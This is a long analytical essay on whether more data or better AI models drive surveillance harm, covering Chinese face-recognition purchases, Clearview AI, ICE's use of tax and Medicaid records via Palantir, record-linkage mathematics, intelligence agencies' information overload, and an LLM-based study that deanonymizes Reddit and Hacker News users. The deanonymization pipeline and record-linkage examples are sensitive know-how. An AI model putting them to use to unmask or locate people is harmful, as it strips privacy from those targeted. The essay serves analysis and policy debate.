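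The study's main weakness is that it counts the software products firms released and doesn't measure error rates before and after the firms trained on police video. A firm could release two more products without getting any better at recognizing faces. The economists partly address this by separately counting face-recognition software that works on video, which needs the most data, and output of that rose too. They also used a neural network to sort products by intended customer, but its labels matched human labels only 72% of the time, so the split between commercial and government software is less certain than the finding that firms with more access to data produced more software.

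### Did the cameras stop protests?

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked what the police gained from their purchases. They used a global news database to collect 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases of face-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

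Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, the researchers estimated the effect using only the unrest that the weather predicted. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder helped predict whether a given prefecture would have unrest too, and police have no obvious reason to buy software because of thunder. The resulting estimate was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38.

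Measuring whether the purchases worked was harder. Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology look as though it caused protests. The researchers instead tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had a weaker effect where police had already bought more AI. With everything measured in standard deviations, their baseline result is:

effect of the weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × stock of police AI

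In a prefecture with an average stock of AI (zero on this scale), the effect is 0.92. One standard deviation more AI reduces it by about a quarter, to 0.69. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference, which is evidence against the explanation that well-run local governments buy more technology and also have fewer protests. The baseline estimate is significant only at the 10% level, but the estimate with all the controls is significant at the 5% level.

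The researchers repeated the test using the product of a prefecture's AI and camera stocks, which is high where police have plenty of both. A one-standard-deviation increase in this product cut the effect of the weather by more than half. High-resolution cameras alone did not suppress unrest.

This is the closest the literature comes to testing whether data and models can replace each other in surveillance, and it suggests that they cannot easily. Police can make only limited use of video if they have nobody to watch it. However, I would not use these results to estimate the elasticity of substitution.

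The regression uses the combined stock of AI software and cameras in place of AI software alone, so it does not isolate how much cameras add to a given amount of software. Police also chose where to buy both, so the purchases were not made at random.

A year after buying the technology, police departments also hired fewer officers, and a larger share of those hires worked at desks rather than on patrol. Within two years of winning a police contract that followed local unrest, a firm had produced about ten more products, an increase of 49%, and such firms were more likely to begin exporting. Beraja and colleagues describe a loop in which unrest leads to purchases, purchases help firms develop better technology, and that technology helps the government control unrest. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

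### Clearview AI's gallery

Clearview AI, an American company, built its gallery by copying pictures of people from websites and social media without asking them. Police upload a photograph of an unknown person and search the gallery for the same face. In March 2022 the gallery held 20 billion images, and 3,100 US law-enforcement clients had bought the software, according to IAPP's *Clearview AI now features 20 billion facial images* (2022). Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images* reports 50 billion images and two million police searches by June 2024. The company now advertises more than 70 billion images, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*. That is over eight images for every person alive, but the images are not spread evenly, so the total does not show how many people the company can identify.

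Customers pay in large part for the size of the gallery. In September 2025, ICE's investigations arm signed a $9.2 million contract with Clearview AI. The contract summary, quoted in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*, describes the database as "the largest and most comprehensive" available and the search technology as "independently tested", so the algorithm is part of the offer too. Governments also have large galleries. ICE's Mobile Fortify app draws on more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). But a passport or visa database contains only people who have dealt with the government, whereas Clearview can find anybody whose face is on a public web page it has copied.

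Regulators have penalized Clearview for building its gallery. Italy's data protection authority fined it €20 million in 2022. In May of that year the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £7.5 million for scraping pictures of UK residents and issued an enforcement notice. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) recounts that Clearview won its first appeal, but that a higher tribunal found largely for the regulator in October 2025. Building the gallery was enough to make Clearview subject to data protection law. According to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview a test of the ICO's reach* (2025), the tribunal held that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for later profiling is itself "behavioural monitoring" under that law, even if no human watches anyone and another organization does the profiling.

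The tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal in December 2025, and the dispute continues. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that an order to delete data could end its business. Clearview has an incentive to exaggerate, but the argument is plausible because the company could license another algorithm if it lost its own, whereas nobody sells a replacement for 70 billion scraped pictures.

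Clearview has also had legal setbacks in North America. In February 2026 an appeal court in British Columbia upheld a finding that its data collection broke the province's privacy law, and in July a US court rejected a settlement and reopened a lawsuit over the same practice. Even so, Clearview's gallery has grown to three and a half times its size in March 2022. In *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová describes the Clearview case as a test of Europe's tools for enforcing data protection rights, and says it is going badly so far. The EU has since banned untargeted scraping of faces to build face recognition databases.

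*Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes an experimental Clearview tool that would follow a face search with automated research into the person's online identity, background and associates. If it works, a better model will let users learn more from each match without Clearview adding any pictures to its gallery.

### Are the leading algorithms interchangeable?

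On good photographs, the leading face recognition algorithms are nearly equal in accuracy. In NIST's one-to-one test, an algorithm decides whether two pictures show the same person. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes results from March 2026 for more than 350 algorithms. The one ranked 112th on border photographs missed 1.08% of true matches, with the threshold set to allow one false match in a million comparisons. Each of the 111 algorithms ranked above it could therefore find at most about another 1% of the true matches.

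Searching a gallery is harder, but the best algorithms do well at that too. In February 2023 an algorithm from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces against a gallery of 12 million, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of matches at a false positive rate of one in a thousand searches. Which algorithm does best depends on the photographs. In 2023 CloudWalk, a Chinese company, came first on faces in profile, SenseTime, also Chinese, on webcam pictures, and NEC on pictures taken at least 12 years apart. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest round in August, but a ranking does not show how far behind the others were.

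Buyers can still choose an inaccurate algorithm. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) notes that one NEC algorithm processed faces much faster than another but missed twenty times as many matches. Since both came from the same company, different access to data is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Most of the test pictures are also much better than what a street camera produces. The main dataset in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* from 2018 had 26.6 million portraits taken in fairly controlled conditions, while the surveillance-style set had only 90,000 faces cropped from video. Blur, poor light and side views remove detail, so two pictures of one person give less similar vectors. A larger gallery causes a different problem, because each additional face is another chance for a stranger to look similar:

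expected false matches per search = gallery size × false match rate per comparison

At one false match per million comparisons, a search of 12 million faces would return about 12 false matches, and a search of 70 billion images would return about 70,000. The operator must then either raise the match threshold, which misses more true matches, or have staff look only at the top few candidates.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two problems interact. Suppose that similarity scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average score is 0 for pictures of different people, 0.7 for two clear pictures of the same person, and 0.55 for a clear and a blurred picture of the same person.

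| Threshold | False matches per search, 1 million faces | False matches per search, 1 billion faces | True matches missed, clear picture | True matches missed, blurred picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 287 | 2% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 0.001 | 1 | 16% | 69% |

With a million faces, the lower threshold works reasonably well. With a billion, it produces hundreds of false matches. The higher threshold removes these but misses more than two-thirds of the blurred pictures. If a better model raised the average score for two clear pictures of the same person to 0.8, it would miss only 2% of clear pictures at the higher threshold. Police could then search a billion faces about as reliably as they could search a million with the old model. So a difference between algorithms that hardly matters at a passport gate can matter a great deal in a search of Clearview's gallery.

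### When more data also means a better model

The formula for harm introduced earlier, with data infrastructure D and model capability M, treats the two as separate inputs. The Chinese contracts show that they are not, because police video helped firms to develop their software. If M depends on D, the full effect of more data on harm H has two parts:

dH/dD = ∂H/∂D + (∂H/∂M × dM/dD)

An unchanged model can achieve more with more operational data, as when Clearview adds pictures to its gallery. Training on the new data can also improve the model itself. An experiment that gave more records to a fixed model would measure only the first effect, so it would understate what data contributes.

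The second part is also harder to reverse. If a court orders a police force to delete its video, a company that has already trained a model on it can keep the model and sell it to a city that never had many cameras. Deleting a gallery has a more direct effect, because the system can no longer identify the people who were in it.

The size of the second part today is uncertain. The contracts date from 2013 to 2019, when face recognition was less mature, and more training faces can add little for clear portraits if the 112th-best algorithm misses only 1% of matches. For portraits, the evidence favours the marginal claim: an agency with a decent algorithm and a small gallery will usually identify more people by enlarging the gallery than by buying the top-ranked software. Better models could still add a lot for blurred faces from street cameras and for galleries of billions, and the police hold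 most of the video needed to train them.

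## What does joining up databases add?

A face match gives police a name at best. To find the person, they also need a record of where someone with that name lives and a way to tell that the record belongs to the same person. Xinjiang's officials could rely on a national identity number that appeared in most of their files. American agencies often have to work from names, birth dates and addresses, which people share, change and misspell.

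### Deciding that two records are one person

Record linkage begins with cleaning. A program puts both files into the same format, so that "13 Feb 1985" and "02/13/85" become the same date.

The program then selects candidates, because comparing every pair of records takes too long. In 2025 ICE asked the tax authority about 1.28 million people. Comparing each of them with 100 million records would take 128 trillion comparisons. If the program compares only records with the same birth date, about 5 billion remain, but it will never find anyone whose birth date a clerk mistyped.

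The third step is to compare records field by field. Basic software checks whether two surnames are identical, while better software also measures how similar they are, so that "Gonzales" and "Gonzalez" count as a near match.

In 1969, the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard method for making the final decision. It uses two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. Typing errors, marriages and house moves keep it below 1. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. The program multiplies the odds of a true match by m/u if the field agrees. If it disagrees, the multiplier is (1 − m)/(1 − u), which lowers the odds.

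odds of a match = starting odds × ratio for field 1 × ratio for field 2 × ...

This multiplication assumes that the fields are independent. For example, two different people who share a surname must be no more likely to share a postcode than two who don't.

The program links pairs whose odds exceed an upper threshold, rejects pairs below a lower one, and sends the rest to a clerk. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same error rates leaves fewer pairs for clerks to check.

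### What one more field is worth

Suppose an agency is looking for one person in a file of 100 million. Before it compares anything, the odds that any given record is the right one are 1 to 100 million. The values of m and u here are illustrative:

| Field | m | u | Ratio if it agrees | Ratio if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 0.98 | 1/25,000 | 24,500 | 0.02 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 1/1,000 | 950 | 0.05 |
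| Postcode | 0.90 | 1/10,000 | 9,000 | 0.10 |

If the birth date and surname both agree:

odds = 1/100,000,000 × 24,500 × 950 ≈ 0.23

Odds of 0.23 to 1 are a probability of 19%, so the record probably belongs to somebody else. If the postcode agrees too:

odds = 0.23 × 9,000 ≈ 2,100

The probability is now above 99.9%.

A better algorithm could not have done this with two fields. In a file of 100 million, about four strangers share the person's birth date and surname, and those two fields can't distinguish their records from the right one. Software that handled every typing error perfectly would have an m of 1 for both fields, but the odds would rise only from 0.23 to 0.25. Good software can do more for people with unusual surnames, though not for those with common ones like Smith. If only one person in 100,000 has the surname, agreement on the two fields gives odds of 23 to 1.

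The difference grows with the number of people being searched for. Searching a file this size by birth date and surname for all 1.28 million people in ICE's request would also return about 5 million people who aren't in the request. Adding the postcode would cut that number to about 500.

Matching is less accurate on real files because their fields are not independent. Relatives often share a surname and a postcode, and twins who live together agree on all three fields, so the odds of picking the right twin are about even. Surnames also recur within a postcode when many families there come from the same place. The formula therefore probably overstates the odds of a correct match in the immigrant neighbourhoods that ICE searches.

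The program would probably also reject true matches for people who have moved, because the odds of a match drop to 0.023 to 1 when the birth date and surname agree but the postcode does not.

### ICE's Palantir platforms

ELITE, the app that ICE officers used in Minneapolis, went into operation on 7 June 2025, according to DHS. Its confidence scores reflect how uncertain many linked addresses are. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026) quotes testimony that 404 Media obtained from an Oregon court case. In it, an ICE official said that officers would choose a denser area over a house with a single pin on the map and a likelihood of "like 10 percent" that the person lived there.

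This makes weak links useful. If ten pins on one street each have an independent 10% chance of being right, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten people lives there. No single pin would justify a visit, but together they are enough to choose the street, and the officers who go there will also meet everyone else who lives on it.

ICE also ordered ImmigrationOS from Palantir in 2025, without competitive bidding. Its advertised functions include choosing enforcement priorities and tracking people who leave the country on their own. It is unclear how ImmigrationOS relates to ELITE. According to 404 Media's *Immigrant rights lawyers file lawsuit over Palantir's ELITE*, the legal group Just Futures Law is suing for the contracts and for any data agreements between ICE and other agencies. ICE justified the lack of competitive bidding by saying that the work was urgent and that only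 Palantir could do it. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues object that ICE's past purchases may have made Palantir the only practical supplier. If so, the agency could replace a language model much more easily than the pipeline around it.

Joining files also gives a single login access to all of them. Loftus reports that new recruits could use ELITE before passing their background checks, and the government never published the privacy assessment that the law requires.

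### The tax addresses

ICE began asking other agencies for addresses in early 2025. In February the acting head of the Social Security Administration gave it tens of thousands of them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Scott Bessent*. In April ICE signed an agreement with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority.

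Fox News' *Tom Homan draws down 700 federal agents from Minneapolis* describes three requests that followed in June. The IRS rejected the first two, for 7.6 million and 7.3 million people, as legally deficient. It accepted the third, for the 1.28 million, and in August returned 47,289 addresses, fewer than 4% of those ICE wanted.

The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the matching. For about 90% of the addresses it released, the IRS had matched a first name, a last name and a Social Security number but had not compared addresses. ICE's address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a zip code. Some of the fields read "Unknown Address" or had no street name, which the IRS admitted in February 2026. It estimated that this affected fewer than 5%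 of the people whose addresses it had disclosed.

The law allows the IRS to release an address only to an agency that supplies the taxpayer's name and address. But ICE was asking for addresses because its own were poor. The shared number solved the technical problem, as it had in Xinjiang, but not the legal one. It also didn't help ICE find the 96% of people whom the IRS did not match. They may have paid no tax, or ICE may not have had the correct number for them.

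Courts have since stopped most of this. On 21 November 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the IRS procedure (*Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service*, 2025). The tax code restricts such disclosures to officers "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal investigation or proceeding, and the government had told the judge that one ICE employee received all of the roughly 47,000 answers. On 5 February 2026, a judge in Boston barred ICE and DHS from looking at or using the addresses they already had (Talwani, 2026, *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*).

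The government won a ruling later that month, when the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the underlying agreement. The opinion, by Edwards (2026), reasoned that the tax code lets the IRS disclose an address in response to a proper request, but it did not cover how the IRS had handled the actual requests. On 8 September the same court considered that question and upheld the November order, finding that the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the tax code (quoted in FedScoop, *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*). The government has also appealed the Boston order, and the court there scheduled a hearing for 7 October 2026.

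### The Medicaid records

ICE has had more success in the fight over Medicaid data. Twenty states sued, and on 12 August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria stopped the health department from sharing their Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump HHS Blocked From Providing Medicaid Data to ICE* (2025) reported. In December he partly reversed himself and let the government share "basic biographical, location, and contact information" from 6 January 2026, because the law clearly authorized it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants' Medicaid data*. These fields are the most important for linking records.

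The December order covered people in the country illegally. But *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports July court filings showing that Medicaid officials had improperly given ICE data on millions of people, which ICE passed on to Palantir. On 3 September Chhabria ruled that ICE may not access the records of immigrants with valid visas. *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (Becker's) reports that he also doubted ICE should see the records of people with temporary protection from deportation, and told the two sides to agree on wording. In another case, a New York judge declined to block a federal health department plan to share aid recipients' data with DHS and other agencies. *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* (Law360) reports that the nonprofits suing had not shown that recipients faced irreparable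 harm.

### What happened when the data stopped

These rulings are the closest thing to an experiment on the marginal claim, because they took data away from an agency that kept its software. If access to addresses was what limited arrests, losing it should have reduced arrests.

Losing the tax data had no visible effect on the total number of arrests. ICE arrested more than 51,000 people in July 2026, according to Cox, five months after the Boston court barred it from using the tax addresses. Even if all 47,289 addresses had each led to an arrest, that would have been less than one month's arrests at the July rate.

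That is weak evidence against the importance of data in general. ICE had regained access to Medicaid addresses a month before it lost the tax addresses, and it had thousands of new officers. Many of the July arrests took place at airports, where officers don't need a home address. The episode does suggest that one address list can replace another, so an agency with Medicaid files, Social Security addresses and a LexisNexis subscription can lose the tax file without much trouble. A court that wanted to reduce arrests by cutting off addresses would have to cut off most of the sources at once. An identifier that several files share may be harder to replace, because without it the agency has to match records by name and birth date.

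The Medicaid rulings might allow a better test. From August 2025 to early January 2026, a court order barred the health department from sharing the data of the 20 states that sued, but it did not protect the other states' data. A researcher could compare how arrests at people's homes changed in the two groups. The states differ in other ways, including how far their police cooperate with ICE, so comparing changes would be more informative than comparing levels. But ICE obtained records it was not supposed to have, so the researcher could not be sure it had lost access to the 20 states' data.

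### Voter rolls, number plates and phones

The government has also expanded SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), the citizenship-check system run by US Citizenship and Immigration Services. Agencies originally used it to check whether individual immigrants qualified for benefits. In 2025 the government connected it to Social Security records and let officials upload long lists, so a state can now check its whole voter roll.

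ICE also wants voter data. Cox reported in August 2026 that the agency was looking for a contractor to handle voter registration and voting-history files so that it could find what it describes as fraud. According to documents described in *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel's Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026), ICE had shared voter data with Palantir by October, and Palantir was preparing to load it into one of ICE's tools. Voter files would add little to a search for people who cannot vote, but they hold current addresses for a large part of the adult population. Linking those addresses to other records would help an agency rule out citizens with similar names or locate citizens.

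A single number plate reader records only that a car passed, but combined records from many towns show where the car has been, and the vehicle register shows who owns it. Flock Safety, the best-known supplier, runs a network that police across the United States can search. Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts, argues that federal agencies often benefit when local police buy such equipment. Flock paused its pilot schemes with federal immigration agencies in August 2025, but a federal officer can still ask a willing police department to run a search. The cameras have become unpopular across the political spectrum, according to journalists in The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026).

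Epstein also claims that, because of automation, the number of people a government employs no longer limits what it can do. But ICE hired more than 12,000 people, which suggests that staffing is still a limit, at least for arrests.

Some of the most revealing data comes from phone apps and is sold through brokers. A brief by the advocacy groups ACLU and CDT in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), cites reporting on several purchases of such data. In one case, from September 2025, ICE planned to buy a tool that tracks hundreds of millions of phones every day. The brief also cites an Associated Press report that the Border Patrol monitors drivers and detains people whose travel looks suspicious.

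A phone's location trail usually carries an advertising code instead of a name. Joining the trail to an address file supplies the name, because a phone is usually at its owner's home overnight and the file lists who lives there. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million mobile phone users in their data. Removing names therefore protects people only until somebody joins the data to another file.

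### Why joining often fails

Consolidating databases is harder than this may suggest. Even within ICE, the addresses in rap sheets and warrants were unstructured and hard to read, which is why DHS says it uses language models in ELITE. Better models can remove obstacles like incompatible formats, and AI agents can now write much of the software that joins files.

Agencies' reluctance to share data is harder to overcome with automation. The IRS turned down requests covering nearly 15 million names before it accepted a request, and states went to court to keep their Medicaid files from ICE. China's one-party government has the same problem. Its officials call databases that do not connect "information islands", and in 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued rules telling departments to share data by default, which suggests they had not been doing so. A year later, Xinjiang's police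 platform was still sending officials to ask in person whether someone had moved to another province.

Even a correct link can lead to a false conclusion if the record is out of date. In October 2025 Texas announced that it had checked more than 18 million registered voters in SAVE and found 2,724 "potential noncitizens". Officials in Travis County, which includes Austin, found that about a quarter of the people flagged there had already shown proof of citizenship. Social Security often does not learn that an immigrant has become a citizen, so its file can still list that person as a noncitizen. Adding a postcode would not help, because SAVE has already found the right record. Xinjiang's police had a similar problem with phones registered in other people's names, which matching on identity numbers could not fix.

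Catching such mistakes depends on checks made after the match. In Texas, the counties wrote to the voters and asked for proof. Under US law on federal matching programs, an agency must similarly notify people and let them verify the information before it acts against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues say it is unsettled whether this law covers ELITE, and they found no clear indication that ICE had notified anyone targeted through the app. Those people may have no chance to correct a wrong address until officers are at the door.

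## When does a stronger model remove the limit?

ICE had working software and wanted more addresses, but other agencies have had far more material than their staff could read. A model that could read it would have let them use what they already held, while another database would only have added to the backlog. Wherever such a backlog remains, the marginal claim is wrong, because a better model would add more harm than more data would.

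Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, makes this case by separating surveillance from spying. He uses "surveillance" to mean recording where people went, what they bought and whom they talked to, and "spying" to mean recording what they said. Phones and payment cards made surveillance of whole populations cheap, but somebody still had to listen to each tapped conversation, and Schneier argues that this need for human labour always limited mass spying. Language models can now summarize an hour-long meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic.

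His examples help show which tasks need a model. An agency could detect secret meetings by looking for pairs of phones that moved towards each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later moving apart. Ordinary database software can do that, given the location records. To find everyone who plans to attend a protest, the agency has to understand what people write to each other, and a keyword search will miss anyone who never uses the expected words.

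### Agencies with more files than readers

Jedlitschka (2012), in *The Lives of Others*, argues that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, processed information extremely well until the end, and that the ageing party leaders who received its reports failed to act on them. He rejects the view that the Stasi collected more than it could process, which seems an obvious conclusion given its size. In 1989 it had 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informants in a country of 16.4 million, and its central card index covered six million people. If he is right, the Stasi's problem in 1989 was a lack of political direction.

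The Stasi did struggle with volume earlier. *»Big Data« als Vision* (Bergien, 2017) describes how security agencies in both Germanys cited an "information flood" to argue for computers. In 1968 the Stasi's records department handled 2.2 million requests to check a person, and a check took four to five weeks. By 1988 it handled 14.6 million, and a check took a few days, even though local offices still sent their requests by courier. West Germany's domestic intelligence agency had a backlog of about 40,000 such checks in July 1973. It also had the far-right NPD's membership files but had not yet entered almost 9,000 of the members in its computer.

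Faster processing probably led to more arrests in West Germany. Police there arrested 58,000 wanted people in 1973, a year after a national computer network called INPOL began to handle searches for people, and 130,000 in 1980. Police experts credited the network, but the state police forces also grew by about 43% between 1970 and 1980, and Bergien warns that the two causes are hard to separate. INPOL doesn't clearly support either side. It helped the police make better use of records they already had, but it was an integration pipeline that delivered those records faster, not a better model.

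Britain is a clearer case. The Intercept (2016) published secret documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, took from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In one from 2010, British officials warned that the domestic security service, MI5, could collect "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully". According to another document, the cause was "a lack of staff and tools". A 2009 study found that PRESTON, a programme that intercepted the communications of people named in warrants, had collected more than five million calls, messages and other items in six months, and that staff had not viewed 97% of them. The agencies had good reason to want to read these communications because they came from known targets.

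Los Angeles Times' *Digital age expanded the NSA’s mission* (2013) also quotes the NSA's research director complaining of a "flood of information" as early as 2004. By 2013 the US intelligence budget included $48.6 million for "Coping with Information Overload", according to The Intercept (2015). A slideshow from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, explained that an analyst who gets three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow it up, but that three hundred leads with ten interesting ones are "probably not much use".

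If each lead takes an hour to check, the first analyst spends three hours for every interesting lead and the second spends thirty. If a model could discard nine-tenths of the second analyst's uninteresting leads without losing any interesting ones, 39 leads would remain. The second analyst would then spend about four hours for every interesting lead, even though the agency had collected nothing new.

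It is unclear how much the agencies lost by leaving material unread. Many of PRESTON's items were presumably trivial, and at a minute each, about 90 full-time staff could have read all five million. MI5 could perhaps have solved that problem by hiring. Reading everything a whole population writes would take far more people. If 60 million people each sent 20 messages a day, reading them at the same speed would take 2.5 million people working eight hours a day. A Stasi scaled up to that population would have had about 330,000 employees. Given enough chips, language models could do this reading, so for this task they remove a limit that no amount of data could.

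A model that reads the collected material itself leaves people with less to do, although somebody still has to check what it flags. Software that could only collect and sort often had the opposite effect. One NSA analyst doubted that technology would help, writing in an internal column that more computer power had often increased the demands on staff because it brought in more for them to look at.

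### Identifying the authors of anonymous posts

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence that a better model can find people in unchanged data. The researchers tried to identify the people behind accounts on Reddit and on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Earlier researchers had identified people from tables of data, for instance by matching anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Free text was harder, because a skilled investigator had to read it.

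The new method automates that work. A language model reads a person's posts and extracts clues such as their job, city and interests. Software turns these clues into a vector and searches for the profiles with the most similar vectors, much as a face recognition system searches its gallery. A model then reasons about the best candidates and either picks one or returns no match. Finally, in a step called calibration, the system gives each match a confidence score so that the user can discard the doubtful ones.

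In the first test, the researchers gave an AI agent with web search the profiles of 338 Hacker News users, after removing names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly identified 226, or 67%. It named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for nearly all the others, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. Lermen and colleagues estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours.

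The second test was larger and ran in the other direction. The researchers started from 987 named profiles on LinkedIn, the professional networking site, and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They compared several methods on the same data:

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, using 332 fixed attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
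| Vector search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then a model reasoning at low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search, then a model reasoning at high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the older method would find about one of the 987 people and the best new one about 445. The posts had not changed, so this is a direct counterexample to the marginal claim. The table also shows that extra reasoning raised recall only when the user required very few mistakes, so a government like Xinjiang's, which tolerates many wrong identifications, would have gained nothing from it.

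These people were easier to identify than most anonymous users. The researchers needed to know who the users were to check the answers, so they chose people who had linked to their LinkedIn page from their Hacker News profile. Such users have little reason to hide and have probably mentioned their employer or city in their posts too. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may therefore be lower for accounts in general, but they expect the rate of wrong guesses to be similar. They also tried the agent on interviews that Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. After checking by hand, they judged that it had identified nine of the 33 scientists it searched for.

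In another, even harder Reddit task, the researchers tried to match people's comments in a large film forum to their comments in smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. At 99% precision, recall was 2.8%, compared with zero for the older method.

This task allows a rough comparison between a better model and more data. At 90% precision, increasing the model's reasoning effort raised recall from 5.2% to 8.5%. With the same model, recall was 3.1% for people who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% for people who had discussed ten or more. The second gap is much larger, which supports the marginal claim, although people who post a lot may be easier to identify for other reasons. It seems that language models made the task possible, and that their recall then depended mostly on how much people had written.

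In both matching tests, everybody the researchers searched for had an account to find. A police force would not know that. If only a share π of the people have an account, precision becomes:

precision = π × T / (π × T + π × W + (1 − π) × F)

Suppose the system matches 45% of account holders correctly (T) and 0.5% to the wrong account (W), and matches 2% of people without accounts to somebody anyway (F). Precision is then 99% if everyone has an account, 71% if one person in ten does, and 18% if one in a hundred does. A user can increase precision by raising the confidence threshold, but the system will then find fewer people. In another Reddit test, the researchers calculated that their system would still find about 9% of the people who could be found, at 90% precision, if only one search in 10,000 had a correct answer.

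A larger pool also makes the search harder. Recall at 90% precision was 68% with 1,000 Hacker News accounts to choose from and 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extend this trend to 100 million accounts and get 27%, but this is a guess, because that pool is over a thousand times larger than any they tested.

Finally, identifying the person behind an anonymous account requires data with names attached. In the larger test the names came from LinkedIn, and in the agent's case from the open web. Linking two anonymous accounts to each other doesn't reveal who wrote them. The method would fail for people who have never published anything about themselves under their own name, unless the searcher had other named records, such as police files or a register of residents. A state with good registers would therefore be able to identify more people with the same model than a private stalker would.

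### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a contract dispute that centered on whether analysis alone can amount to surveillance. Anthropic's model Claude was running on the US military's classified networks under terms that barred its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace these terms with permission for "any lawful use".

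*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) points out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. It argues that each record may reveal little, but powerful AI can assemble them into a picture of anybody's life "automatically and at massive scale". On this view, the data is already for sale, and what was missing was the ability to put it together. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) cites a report in The Atlantic that the Pentagon wanted Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card transactions and Google searches.

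The Pentagon's chief technology officer replied that no further restriction was needed, because law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. But according to Just Security, the Pentagon does not count buying commercial data as mass domestic surveillance. It distinguishes between forcing a phone company to hand over location records, which requires a warrant, and buying similar records from a broker. If what counts as surveillance depends on how the government obtains the data, then analyzing lawfully purchased data with a better model would not count, however much the analysis reveals.

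The purchases are large enough for the difference to matter. Just Security lists reports that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and that several branches of the military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. Human analysts could look at only a tiny fraction of this data.

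The Pentagon persisted even to the point of threatening to blacklist a supplier it already relied on. This may be evidence that models matter a great deal for this work, but there are other explanations. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, said the dispute was "about personalities and politics" much more than policy. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was reasonable for the Pentagon to want full control of its own capabilities within the law. The Pentagon might have objected to any supplier's veto, whether or not it planned to use Claude on purchased data.

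In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. OpenAI says its deal bans mass domestic surveillance, but Axios reports that the deal does not explicitly rule out analyzing purchased data. The Pentagon could replace one model with another, much as ICE could replace one address list with another. Even if the ability to analyze data is what limits harmful uses, one company's refusal does little to strengthen that limit.

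The Pentagon had threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to force the removal of its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because one labels Anthropic a security risk and the other treats Claude as essential to national security. The Pentagon then moved to blacklist the company from defence contracting, and Anthropic sued, according to Just Security. Because the lawsuit is over the blacklisting, it may not settle whether analysing purchased data counts as surveillance.

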